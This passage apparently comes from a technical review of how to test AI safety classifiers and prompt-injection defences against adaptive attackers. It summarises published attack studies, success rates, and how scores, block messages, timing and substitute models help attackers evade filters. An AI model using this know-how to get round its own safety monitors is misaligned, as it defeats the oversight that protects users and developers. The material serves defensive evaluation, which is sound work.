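Reš and colleagues measured only the defence-unaware level. They used 22 fixed types of attack on 33 models, and scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how fully it met the harmful request. With the defence, the share scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. They state that they don't claim robustness against attackers who know the rule. The test prompts were new to the defence, but the result may be optimistic even for unaware attackers, because an automated search had chosen the rule using 230 prompts built with the same 22 types of attack.

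The scale also measures only the attacker's knowledge of the defence. A rule-aware attacker with ten attempts may well do worse than an unaware attacker with ten thousand, so a report that gives only the knowledge level omits much of what determines the result.

*Verifying Intent and Harm* (Thota, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence with three language-model components. One assesses the user's intent, another assesses the harm in the answer, and a third settles disagreements. The attacker knows this architecture but can't see each component's private instructions or what the components write to each other. On the AlcaTRAz scale, this attacker is defence-aware.

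A language model represented the attacker by rewriting 8,413 harmful requests so that their purpose looked innocent to the component that assesses intent. The average attack success rate rose from 4.1% to 7.3% against the full defence, and from 12.8% to 21.9% against a single model doing the same job. A variant of the attack that also tried to influence the component that settles disagreements reached 8.9% against the full defence.

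These increases are smaller than those in the image studies, but the attacker also did less. The rewriting model got no feedback from the defence and tried again only if its rewrite failed a check that it still asked for the same thing. Nobody examined the failures to design a better attack, whereas Carlini and Wagner did so after their first attempt.

The rise of 3.2 points also doesn't measure the access effect of knowing the architecture, because the attacker learned the architecture and disguised the requests at the same time. An outsider might well disguise a request without knowing anything about the defence, and Thota and colleagues say that their disguises were already familiar from earlier work. To separate the two effects, they could have had the same model disguise the same requests without telling it about the architecture. If that had also produced 7.3%, knowing the architecture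 would not have helped this attacker.

Li and colleagues did not test defence-aware attacks, in which the attacker knows the system's instructions, filtering rules or detection method and designs attacks to get round them. They list these attacks as future work. One of the eight defences they compared, a language model that screens answers for attacks, reduced attack success to 27.33%. They measured this only against attackers who weren't trying to get past the screening model.

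### Designing the test

A sound test starts from a precise claim. For example, the owners of the ticket filter might claim that a seller can't get more than 5% of 200 prohibited adverts past it within 40 hours and 2,000 attempts, if the seller has read the policy and sees only "blocked" or "allowed". This claim specifies the attacker's knowledge, feedback, time and number of attempts, so testers can tell what would refute it. If someone with the filter's weights got more than 5% through, that would be useful to know but wouldn't refute the claim.

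The owners should set the policy, the threshold and the definition of success before testing begins. If they retrain the filter halfway through, later testers face a different filter. They also need to report the false-alarm rate, since a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. In Reš and colleagues' experiments, a rival to the AlcaTRAz defence held the average score for harmful requests to 1.30 out of 10, compared with AlcaTRAz's 4.48, but it also cut the average score for answers to harmless questions from 8.62 to 1.10. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

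Next, the owners add access one item at a time. With two items, the policy text and the scores, they need four groups of testers: one with neither, one with only the policy text, one with only the scores, and one with both. Each further item doubles the number of groups, so five items would need 32. Adding the items in a fixed order takes only six groups for five items, but the results then depend on the order, because an item's access effect depends on what the testers already have.

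Every group must have the same budget, including computing time and time spent reading the design document, which are easy to overlook. Testers with a copy of the filter can try thousands of drafts on it privately and send the site only the best one. If the owners count only the attempts that reach the site, this group will appear to have used hardly any budget.

Each group needs its own testers, because people can't forget a policy once they have read it. If one team works for a week without the policy and then a week with it, the second week's result also reflects experience gained in the first. Suppose such a team gets 20 of 100 adverts through by the end of the first week and 50 by the end of the second, while a comparison team that works both weeks without the policy goes from 20 to 35. Only 15 of the first team's 30 extra adverts are then due to the policy. The owners should also assign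 testers to groups at random, because otherwise the group with the most access may have the best people. Automated attackers make it easier to keep the groups separate, since testers can start a fresh copy of the program with no record of the earlier run.

One search per group isn't enough, because a search can easily go down a blind alley. If each independent search has a 30% chance of finding a serious weakness, a single search misses it 70% of the time, five searches all miss it 17% of the time, and ten all miss it about 3% of the time. Every group must get the same number of searches. Suppose the policy is useless and each search has a 20% chance of success with or without it. If the group with the policy runs five searches and the other group runs one, the chances of at least one success are 67% and 20%, and the owners will probably credit the policy with an effect it doesn't have. (They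 should also publish the results of all the searches, and the spread between them helps in working out a confidence interval.)

The testers should develop an attack on one set of requests and score it on another. Otherwise luck in choosing the attack inflates the result. If they try 200 variants of an attack on ten requests, and each variant has an independent 20% chance of working on each request, there is a 72% chance that at least one variant works on six or more. That variant would still work on only about 20% of new requests. Using separate sets matters most for a claimed universal jailbreak, which has to work on requests that its inventor never tried. It matters less when an attacker wants the answer to one particular question, since getting that answer once is enough.

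Finally, someone has to check that each apparent success contains the prohibited content, because an answer can get past a classifier by being vague, wrong or about something else. Thota and colleagues counted a success only when the model produced harmful content and the defence let it through. They also used a language model to check that each rewritten request kept its harmful aim. Two people checked 1,000 of the rewrites, and the model's judgements matched theirs on 91.7%.

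Scoring errors matter more when real successes are rare. If an attack works 2% of the time, and an automated scorer wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 7%, and about 70% of the recorded successes will be false. When few successes are recorded, people can read them all. It also helps if the scorer is independent of the defence. Reš and colleagues used the same language model to guide the search for their rule and to score the final test, and they acknowledge that the rule may have adapted to that model's preferences.

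Testers should also check that their attack works at all. Against one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, two standard versions of an attack had succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, although they normally perform about equally well. The researchers suspected a fault, read the code and found that it left out a usual step of the attack. Running each attack first against an undefended system, or against a filter with a known weakness, will catch many such faults.

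### Can an adaptive test rank defences?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. Language models that can read a paper and write code may be changing that. One objection to adaptive attacks is that the results depend on the attackers' ingenuity as well as on the defence, so they can't establish which of two defences is better. A static test gives every defence the same attacks, and anyone can repeat it.

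A static test can rank defences wrongly. In Carlini and Wagner's results, when the attacker knew of no detector, the detector with the extra class caught 98.5% of altered digits and the one that relies on randomness caught 75%. (The extra-class detector had learned from examples of the same attack, which probably accounts for much of its lead.) Attackers with perfect knowledge beat both, but the extra-class detector was easier to beat. It took an average alteration of 2.26 on Carlini and Wagner's scale, compared with 3.68 for the random detector and 2.05 with no detector.

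Carlini and Wagner designed a different attack for each detector but could still make this comparison because they measured the results on the same scale. An adaptive test can likewise fix the claim, the access, the budget, the number of searches and the definition of success, while leaving attackers free to use whatever attack works best.

The objection still holds for close results. If one team gets 30% of its attacks past filter A and another team gets 10% past filter B, the second team may just have been worse at attacking. Having both teams attack both filters, in opposite orders, removes some of this uncertainty, though what a team learns from the first filter may help it with the second. With only a few teams, ranking filters that differ by a few percentage points would be unwise.

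A successful attack is also stronger evidence than a failed one. If any team gets 60% of its attacks past a filter within the stated budget, the filter is at least that weak against attackers with that budget, however the team came up with the attack. A team that gets 5% through has shown much less, because a better team might get 60%.

Static tests remain useful as quick first checks. Carlini and Wagner recommend starting with an attacker who is unaware of the defence, since a detector that fails against this attacker will also fail against informed ones. Testers can also replay old attacks on a retrained classifier.

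## How classifiers fail when attackers adapt

When an attack gets past a classifier, the developer needs to know why it worked, because a repair aimed at the wrong cause may stop only the attacks that testers found. Four causes come up repeatedly in published tests. Some classifiers have learned to recognise known attacks instead of prohibited content. Some interpret an input differently from the model they guard. Some produce scores that mislead an attacker's search program, so a weak classifier looks strong. And several layers of defence can all miss the same attacks.

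### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The broadest evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, who tested 12 defences. Two address jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get prohibited content out of a model. The other ten address prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads for a user, such as an email, to make the model act against that user's interests.

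For eight of the defences, the researchers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which a model can send emails or edit a calendar. A language model wrote attack texts, received the results of its earlier attempts, and had up to 800 queries per scenario. For the other four, the researchers trained an attacking model by trial and error. They gave it the methods section of the paper behind each defence and allowed it 32 runs of five attempts per item.

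Training the model to resist attacks helped very little. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on every item. Adding instructions to the prompt did no better. One such defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. With it, adaptive attacks on Gemini-2.5 Pro succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 100% with no defence.

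The four filter models are the closest to safety classifiers. Three are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks, and the fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google product. The search program received each filter's score as well as its decision, which is more feedback than outsiders usually get.

| Filter | Gemini-2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini-2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
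|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter. A developer who tested a filter only on that model with that attack would have reported perfect protection that had nothing to do with the filter. The researchers left out some tasks for Protect AI alone, so its 81% doesn't mean that the filter helped attackers. PIGuard did best, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. The filters also slowed the attackers somewhat. Successful searches against Gemini took a median of 13 queries without a filter and 21 to 46 with one.

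The researchers' public contest covered some of these defences and offered $20,000 in prizes. The organisers hid the models' names and didn't tell participants that a defence might be present, but participants could watch the model's reasoning and tool use. Between them, they beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person always succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69%. Much of this gap arose because many people tried each scenario and the program ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

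The share of contest submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of a filter's strength. In one challenge, 24% of submissions got past Gemini-2.5 Flash with PromptGuard in place, and 9% without it. Participants won money for the shortest successful attack, so they had good reason to resubmit attacks that already worked. Different people may also have worked on different challenges.

The success rates that Nasr and colleagues report can't be used to rank the defences, because they kept each defence's original benchmark where they could. They also left computing power unrestricted, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so a 90% success rate doesn't mean that 90% of real attackers would succeed. The filters were designed to detect injected instructions, and the success rates may not apply to classifiers that detect other content, such as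 weapons instructions.

### Learning the attack instead of the content

Suppose most of the adverts for counterfeit tickets in the ticket filter's training data were in capital letters. The filter can reach a high detection rate by flagging capitals, although they have nothing to do with whether a ticket is genuine. A test on similar adverts won't reveal the mistake, because the shortcut works on those too, but a counterfeiter can get past the filter by writing in lower case.

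Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, compared several public classifiers on different kinds of harmful request. Prompt-Guard-2-86M flagged 61% of requests to which an automated search had added odd strings of text, but only 9% of the plainly worded harmful questions in one collection. It is designed to detect attacks, so the low figure isn't necessarily a fault, but it shows how different detecting attacks can be from detecting harmful content. WildGuard, which does look for harmful content, flagged 99% of the same plain questions and nearly all the requests with odd strings, but only 55% of requests that a language model had rewritten, over several rounds, into natural prose.

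One response is to train a detector without any unsafe examples, so that it can't depend on known attacks. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, built detectors that learn what a model's activations look like on safe material and flag whatever looks unusual. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar safe items, their simpler detector caught 26% to 68% of unsafe items, depending on the monitored model. A basic probe trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 88% to 96%.

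The simpler detector also raised false alarms on between 12% and 92% of items from two kinds of harmless text that were missing from its training data. It had learned to recognise familiar text, which is no better for detecting harm than memorising a list of old attacks.

### Reading the input differently from the model

An attacker needs an input that the classifier labels harmless but that still gets a harmful answer from the model. If the classifier is a separate model, the attacker can pursue these two aims fairly independently, and any input that the two models interpret differently is a possible attack.

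Lee and colleagues propose LADE, a defence meant to close this gap by using the guarded model's own output. Before a language model writes the first word of an answer, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment it might start with. These probabilities tend to differ between harmful and harmless requests, even for words the model is unlikely to choose. LADE compares 500 of a new request's probabilities with those for known harmful requests, and blocks the request if they are close enough.

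Lee and colleagues then tested LADE against an attacker who knew everything about it, including the threshold and the stored requests. They ran similar attacks against four separate classifiers, using the same 50 harmful prompts and number of search steps for each. The table gives the share of prompts that each defence flagged.

| Defence | Attack that ignores the defence | Attack aimed at the defence |
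|---|---|---|
| LADE | 100% | 48% |
| WildGuard-7B | 99.7% | 22% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 100% | 2% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 91.7% | 0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2-86M | 61.3% | 0% |

These are detection rates, and subtracting them from 100% doesn't give the attack success rate. A prompt that LADE missed may still have failed to get a harmful answer, so the attack succeeded on at most 52% of prompts.

Lee and colleagues attribute LADE's lead to its use of the guarded model's own first-word probabilities. An attacker has to change these enough to get past LADE while still making the same model give a harmful answer. This explanation is plausible, but the five defences also differ in size, training and method, and the test used one type of attack on 50 prompts. A better test would compare two detectors trained on the same examples, one using the guarded model's output and the other using a separate model's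 output.

A classifier can also fail because it lacks context that the model has. Many of the injections that got past the filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests looked like routine office instructions. Whether such an instruction is an attack depends on what the user asked for, so a filter that sees only the instruction can't flag it without also flagging many legitimate ones. Anthropic's older answer classifier had a similar problem because it read each answer without the question.

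MELON, another of the 12 defences, checks for injected instructions by running the guarded model a second time with the user's request replaced by a secret, harmless one. If the model takes the same actions in both runs, MELON concludes that they came from an injected instruction. MELON can miss an injection if the model responds to it differently in the two runs. Without information about MELON, the search program found texts by chance that worked only in the original run, and succeeded in 76% of scenarios with Llama-3.3-70B. Given full details of MELON, it succeeded in 95%.

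### Scores that mislead the attacker

A classifier can be hard to attack with one method but still easy to beat with another. Random noise in the ticket filter's scores was one example, and rounding the scores is another. If every blocked advert gets exactly 1.00, a search program can't use the scores to compare its blocked drafts, but the filter still lets through the same adverts as before.

Researchers first met this problem with image classifiers. An attacker with access to a classifier's internals can compute its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, and follow it towards a successful attack. Some defences made the gradient random or useless without improving the classifier's decisions. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found this weakness in the seven conference defences mentioned earlier,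 which adaptive attacks beat that year.

They also listed warning signs. A clear one is that an attack with weaker access does better than an attack with stronger access. An attacker with the internals can always ignore them and copy the outsider's method, so if he does worse, his attack probably has a fault or is following a misleading signal. It is also suspicious if random guessing finds failures that a guided search misses, or if a search still fails when it may change the image without limit. (It could simply replace the picture with a different one.)

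A version of the first warning sign appears in Nasr and colleagues' contest. The participants didn't know about the filters and couldn't see the filters' scores, but together they succeeded in every scenario, including the ones where the search program failed. The comparison is rough because there were many participants and only one search program. Even so, a developer who had run only the search program would have been wrong to treat its failures as evidence of a strong defence.

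Stopping an attack search early can also make a defence look stronger than it is. When Nasr and colleagues trained a model to attack a defence called Data Sentinel, its early attempts all failed with similarly low scores. Partway through training, it found a few attempts that partly worked, then improved rapidly until it beat the defence. Scores can overstate an attack's success as well. Against another defence, the attacking model earned high scores by repeating a string many times without really succeeding, so the researchers checked all successful attacks by hand.

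*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) provides a more detailed example. JBShield computes two scores from a model's activations, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its designers had reported that adaptive attacks never succeeded against it in this setting.

Derya and Sunar gave their attacker the internals of both the model and the detector, JBShield, and tested it mainly on sets of 100 prompts. An attack that weakened the model's refusals but ignored JBShield got past both on 1% to 6% of the prompts for which the search produced a candidate. An attack that tried to lower both of JBShield's scores did only a little better, at 14% with the two scores weighted equally, because lowering one score tended to raise the other. An attack on the harmful-content score alone reached 50%. The attacker needed to lower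 only one score, and trying to lower both had hidden how weak JBShield's detection rule was.

Derya and Sunar's final attack also weakened the model's refusals, and they report a best result of 53.4% for it in the original set-up, compared with 50% for the earlier attack. These percentages exclude prompts for which the search produced no candidate. The final attack succeeded with 47 of 88 candidates and the earlier one with 47 of 94, so each succeeded on 47 of the 100 prompts. Combining the aims therefore added less than the percentages suggest.

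### Layers with the same blind spots

The benefit of a second layer depends partly on the rule for combining it with the first. Suppose two classifiers each catch 90% of attacks, raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary messages, and make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either classifier objects | 99% | 1.99% |
| Flag only if both object | 81% | 0.01% |

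JBShield flags an input only when both of its classifiers do. This keeps the false-alarm rate low, but an attacker has to beat only one classifier and can choose the easier one.

The first rule is safer, but the 99% figure assumes that the filters make independent mistakes. The ticket filter misses 50 of 1,000 bad adverts. Suppose the owners add a second filter that also misses 50, and flag an advert if either filter objects. If the mistakes are independent, only two or three adverts get past both. If the owners trained both filters on the same examples, perhaps 40 do. In that case, a seller who has found an advert that gets past the first filter has an 80% chance of getting it past the second, instead of 5%.

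Published results suggest that quite different classifiers do share blind spots. The rewriting attack that got past WildGuard so often was also the hardest of five kinds of jailbreak for LADE, which caught 78%, and for Llama-Guard-4, which caught 30%. In Derya and Sunar's tests of nine standard attacks, it was the hardest for JBShield as well, at 77%. WildGuard reads text, JBShield uses activations and LADE uses first-word probabilities, so different sources of information didn't remove the common weakness. (Some of the misses may be correct, because rewriting can dilute a request until it is no longer harmful.)

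A developer can't work out how often two layers miss the same prompt from each layer's detection rate alone, even when both rates are for the same kind of attack. WildGuard missed 45% of the rewritten requests and LADE missed 22%. Both would miss about 10% of the requests if their mistakes were independent, but as many as 22% if WildGuard missed everything that LADE did. A developer can measure the overlap by recording each layer's decision on every prompt, including prompts that another layer has already blocked.

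Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined, but they don't give success rates. Three of their four filters were trained in the same basic way, so those three may well make many of the same mistakes.

### Weak, or only exposed?

A successful adaptive attack doesn't always mean that the defence depended on secrecy. Knowing about a defence can raise an attacker's success rate by no more than the share of attacks the defence stopped without that knowledge. MELON stopped 24% of attacks by a program that knew nothing about it, so full knowledge could have added at most 24 percentage points to the program's success rate, and it added 19. MELON relies explicitly on a secret, but an attacker could usually beat it without learning the secret.

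Chen and colleagues' simpler detector is more clearly weak. On the Gemma 4 model, it caught 26% of unsafe items at the 5% false-alarm setting, even though none of the attacks in that collection were adapted to the detector and many of the items were ordinary harmful requests. Keeping the design secret would not help it catch the 74% it missed, so its developers need a better detector before secrecy matters much.

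JBShield looked much stronger before an attack targeted it specifically. The gap between 6% and 53% does not isolate the effect of access to the detector's internals, because the attacker's goal changed as well as how they used those internals.

### Which repairs last

A repair is durable if it still helps after attackers have had a chance to adapt to it, so replaying the old attacks isn't enough to test durability.

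Recalibrating JBShield did not reliably help. Derya and Sunar rebuilt its reference values and thresholds with five different numbers of examples and reran their attack each time. The attack succeeded on 44% to 64% of candidate prompts. Recalibration did not change the rule that both scores had to be high, which was the weakness the attack exploited.

A more common repair is to add newly found attacks to a classifier's examples. Lee and colleagues tried this by storing prompts that had got past LADE and blocking new ones that resembled them. LADE then caught 93.5% of other attacks of the same kind, up from 42%. They also reran the adaptive attack against the repaired version, which caught 96% of prompts before the attack adapted and 48% afterwards. The original version caught 24% under re-optimised attack. The repair therefore still helped against an adaptive attack, but far less than the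 first test suggested.

Even that gain is uncertain. False alarms rose from 2.2% to 5.4%, and loosening the original version's threshold to allow the same rate might also have caught more attacks. The original version had also caught 48% in the earlier adaptive test on the same model, twice its result in the second test. That difference is as large as the apparent benefit of the repair.

A small amount of labelled data can quickly improve a detector on similar material. Chen and colleagues adjusted their detectors using 1% of the unsafe items and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones. The simpler detector then caught between 68% and 98% of the remaining unsafe items, and its false alarms on the unfamiliar harmless material fell to 4.1% or less. But the remaining items came from the same collections as the labelled ones, so these results are weak evidence of how well the detector would handle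 new attacks.

Training a classifier on a fixed collection of known attacks has usually failed once attackers adapted. Retraining works better if the developer keeps generating new attacks against the current version during training, as in the adversarial training that has remained effective for image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues note that even this protects only against the types of attack used in training.

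The alternative is to change what the classifier reads or how it decides. Derya and Sunar replaced JBShield with a new detector that takes 15 measurements from three layers of the model. It flags a prompt if these measurements fit neither ordinary harmless prompts nor plainly harmful ones. It leaves the plainly harmful prompts for the model to refuse. The new detector caught all 164 prompts from their earlier attacks. When they designed new attacks with full knowledge of the detector, the best attack succeeded on 7% of prompts and needed 13 times as many search steps.

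This is a much better result than JBShield's, but the detector's designers also designed the attacks, and they tested only one model. Both attacks tried to make prompts resemble harmless ones. The detector also passes prompts that resemble plainly harmful ones, and the test didn't cover that way of getting past it. The detector caught only 58% of the rewritten requests that the other classifiers had trouble detecting, fewer than JBShield did. An attacker might do better by rewriting requests, which is an older method, than by using the attacks designed for this detector.

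The figures are also based on a 5% false-alarm rate, which is high for a widely used service. At 1%, the new detector caught 81% of the earlier attack prompts, compared with all of them at 5%. Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in its month-long trial, so its false-alarm rate on that traffic was at most 0.05%.

Anthropic's move from its first classifiers to Constitutional Classifiers++ is the best-tested change of architecture. One classifier now reads the request and answer together, which addresses a cause of failure instead of particular attacks, and with the added probe, an attacker has to deal with two different sources of information. The test result is encouraging, although one attack still worked on more than five of the eight target questions. But the company changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show how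 long the improvement will last, because attackers have had less time to study the new system than the old one.

Some architectural changes can remove a route of attack entirely. Nasr and colleagues left out a group of prompt-injection defences in which the model decides what actions to take before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an injected instruction comes too late to change the plan, however it is worded. These defences suit only a limited set of tasks, since a user may want the model to read an email and then do what it asks. They also can't stop jailbreaks, because the attack is in the user's request, which the model has to read before planning.

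## How much scores and other feedback help an attacker

Nasr and colleagues attacked four filter models with a search program that could read each filter's score. Ordinary customers usually can't see these scores, so a developer needs to know how much harder the same attack would be without them.

### Near misses and distant misses

Suppose a seller of counterfeit tickets has ten wording choices to make in an advert, each with two options, and the ticket filter passes the advert only if all ten choices are right. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible adverts, and one of them works. If the only feedback on a failed advert is "blocked", he can't tell an advert with nine right choices from one with none. He has to try the adverts one by one, which takes about 512 attempts on average.

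Suppose the site also shows him a score that falls a little for each right choice. He can change one choice at a time and keep the changes that lower the score, so he needs at most 11 attempts. The filter makes the same decisions in both cases, but the score cuts his work by a factor of about fifty.

The example makes scores look more useful than they may be in practice, because each choice affects the score separately. With a real classifier, one change may help only in combination with another, so a search that follows the score can get stuck. Scores can also mislead, as when lowering one of JBShield's two scores tended to raise the other.

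### Counting the information in a reply

Information theory gives a rough way to compare kinds of feedback. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If the owners of the ticket filter draw a secret rule from 1,024 equally likely ones, identifying it takes 10 bits of information, since log₂ 1,024 = 10. A reply of "blocked" or "allowed" gives at most 1 bit, so a seller needs at least 10 queries on average to identify the rule.

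A reply carries a full bit only if the seller thought both outcomes equally likely. If a share *p* of attempts pass, the average reply carries

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

When only 1% of attempts pass, the seller expects to be blocked and learns little when he is. Each result gives him at most about 0.08 bits on average, so the minimum rises to 10/0.0808, or about 124 queries.

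| Share of attempts that pass | Bits per reply | Minimum average queries to identify the rule | Average attempts until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 124 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 877 | 1,000 |

The last column assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. In the 1% row, the seller needs 100 attempts on average to get an advert through, which is fewer than the minimum he would need to identify the rule. He doesn't need to identify the rule if he only wants to get one advert through.

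A score shown to two decimal places can take 101 values, so it carries up to log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, and the minimum drops to two queries. The seller would need more in practice, because some scores are much more common than others and part of the information in a score is about his own advert, not the rule.

Knowing about the defence also reduces the number of queries an attacker needs. If a leaked policy document rules out all but 64 of the 1,024 rules, the seller has to learn only 6 bits from replies instead of 10. This is one reason the access effect of a document depends on the feedback the attacker already gets.

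These figures are lower limits and don't predict how long a real attack will take. Nobody can list the rules that a large neural network might have learned, let alone say how likely each one is. The arithmetic is more useful for comparing replies. A stream of "blocked" replies gives an attacker very little information, but enough queries can make up for that.

### Learning a classifier by querying it

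For simple classifiers, the number of queries an attacker needs to reconstruct the score can be calculated exactly. A linear score is a constant plus a fixed weight for each feature of the input. Suppose the ticket filter gives a plain advert 0.20, the same advert with "guaranteed" added 0.45, and the same advert with "cash only" added 0.60. The weights of the two phrases must be 0.25 and 0.40, so an advert with both will score 0.85. With *d* features, the unknowns are *d* weights and the constant, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to determine a noise-free linear score.

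Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models hosted on commercial prediction services. One was a classifier for handwritten digits that they had trained in their own Amazon account. Copying it took 650 queries and cost seven cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

They also measured what happened when a service gave only its decision. For linear classifiers with two classes, the most precise method took about 2,050 queries on average, roughly 50 times as many as with scores. A less exact copy, which agreed with the original on more than 99% of tested inputs, took 827 queries. This comparison comes close to measuring the effect of scores alone, because the classifiers were the same in both cases. The attack methods had to differ, because the one that uses scores can't run without them.

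An attacker can get past a classifier without having a copy of it. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) develops a theory of this easier goal. Its attacker sees only the classifier's decisions and starts with one message that the classifier flags and one that it allows. Each change to the message he would ideally send makes it less useful to him, because a spam email with half its words altered sells less. He wants to find the version that gets through with the least loss of usefulness.

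Lowd and Meek proved that the difficulty depends on the kind of classifier:

- If the classifier is linear and its features can take any numerical value, the attacker can get as close as he likes to the cheapest version, with a number of queries that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem.
- If the classifier is linear and each feature is simply present or absent, even finding out whether a given feature ever matters is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. The attacker can still find a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.
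- If the classifier can be any logical formula, there may be no better method than trying everything. A formula might allow only two messages, for instance, and knowing one of them gives the attacker no clue to the other.

The second result matters most to anyone who hopes to rely on secrecy, because the attacker gets past the classifier with little effort even though part of it stays hidden from him. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the first result to a wider family, in which either the flagged or the allowed inputs form a single region without dents or holes. There too, the attacker can find an input that evades detection with nearly the smallest change needed, without working out the region's boundary.

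Lowd and Meek then tried their method on two kinds of linear spam filter, trained on 500,000 emails. They ran it 1,000 times for each filter and each list of words that the attacker could change. The table gives the median number of queries.

| Words the attacker could change | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum-entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
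| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

In each case, at least half of the messages were within 17% of the lowest possible cost. Random words worked as well as common ones, so the attacker saved queries because the list was shorter, not because its words were common. The medians exclude the 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered. But Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they expected that someone who knew about spam could succeed with far fewer queries.

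Real safety classifiers differ from this theory in several ways, most of which make the attacker's job harder. Lowd and Meek's attacker can set each feature as he likes, but someone who rewords a request to a language model changes many of the classifier's internal features at once and can't easily tell which. The reworded request also has to get a useful answer from the guarded model, whereas a spam email only has to reach a reader. If the classifier checks the model's answer, the attacker controls the classifier's input only indirectly, and the same request may produce a different answer next time.

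Larger models also take more queries to copy. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied neural networks with about 1,000 parameters from decisions alone, using about 108,000 queries on average, or 100 per parameter. At that rate, a classifier with billions of parameters would take hundreds of billions of queries to copy, which is far too many to be practical. However, an attacker can get past a classifier without copying it.

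Lowd and Meek left open how noise affects the attacker, and whether what he learns about a classifier today will still help him after the owners retrain it. Other differences favour the attacker, who can use a language model to suggest rewordings and can start from jailbreaks that worked elsewhere. The theory therefore gives no reliable estimate of how many queries he would need against a modern classifier, but it does show that hiding the score does not guarantee safety, even when he learns very little from each reply.

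### Other channels

A provider that hides the score may still reveal which component blocked a request. Naming one of three components conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, but this can help an attacker much more than its size suggests. Similarly, a thief may need up to 10,000 tries to open a lock with two wheels of 100 positions each, but at most 200 if the lock shows when the first wheel is right, because the thief can then set the wheels one at a time.

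*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a pipeline that earlier attacks had beaten 0% of the time. When attackers could tell which component had blocked a request, 71% of requests got through, and the attack took 507 hours on a high-end processor. When they transferred an attack from a substitute pipeline, 33% got through, and the attack took 15 hours. The gap between 71% and 33% doesn't cleanly measure how much component feedback helps, because the two attacks also differed in other ways.

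Response time can also give an attacker information. If a request classifier blocks an item before the main model starts work, the refusal may arrive sooner than one from a later component. The length of a classifier's own output can affect the timing too. *Time Will Tell* (2024) shows that an attacker can accurately infer a language model's classification result from timing and the lengths of its input and output. Timing adds nothing for an attacker who has already seen "blocked", unless it also reveals which component blocked the item or exposes a flag that the provider meant to hide.

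An attacker could learn far more from a monitor's written reasoning than from a score. A score of 0.74 shows the ticket seller that he is close, while a sentence such as "the advert offers a seat number that doesn't exist" shows him what to change. The sentence may be wrong, since a language model's stated reason for a decision isn't always the real one. Attackers learn least from a policy category such as "cyber", which mostly repeats what they already know about their own request.

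The last channel lies outside the provider's system. If a public model resembles the secret classifier, an attacker can develop attacks on the public model and then use them against the classifier, and the provider sees none of the practice. *Targeting Alignment* (Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks developed on a substitute classifier succeeded against the Llama 2 model 70% of the time, compared with 22% for attacks developed on the model directly. However, building the substitute required half of that model's own weights. An outsider attacking a model that runs only on its provider's servers wouldn't have those weights and would have to use a model that is merely similar.

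### What hiding the scores buys

Hiding scores stops many existing attack tools from working. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that most earlier automated attacks relied on scores or other rich feedback. But hiding scores doesn't make a classifier safe. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that blocked-or-allowed replies were enough to find universal jailbreaks for two deployed classifiers, one from Anthropic (about 660,000 queries) and one from OpenAI (about 800,000 queries). The accounts used were exempt from bans.

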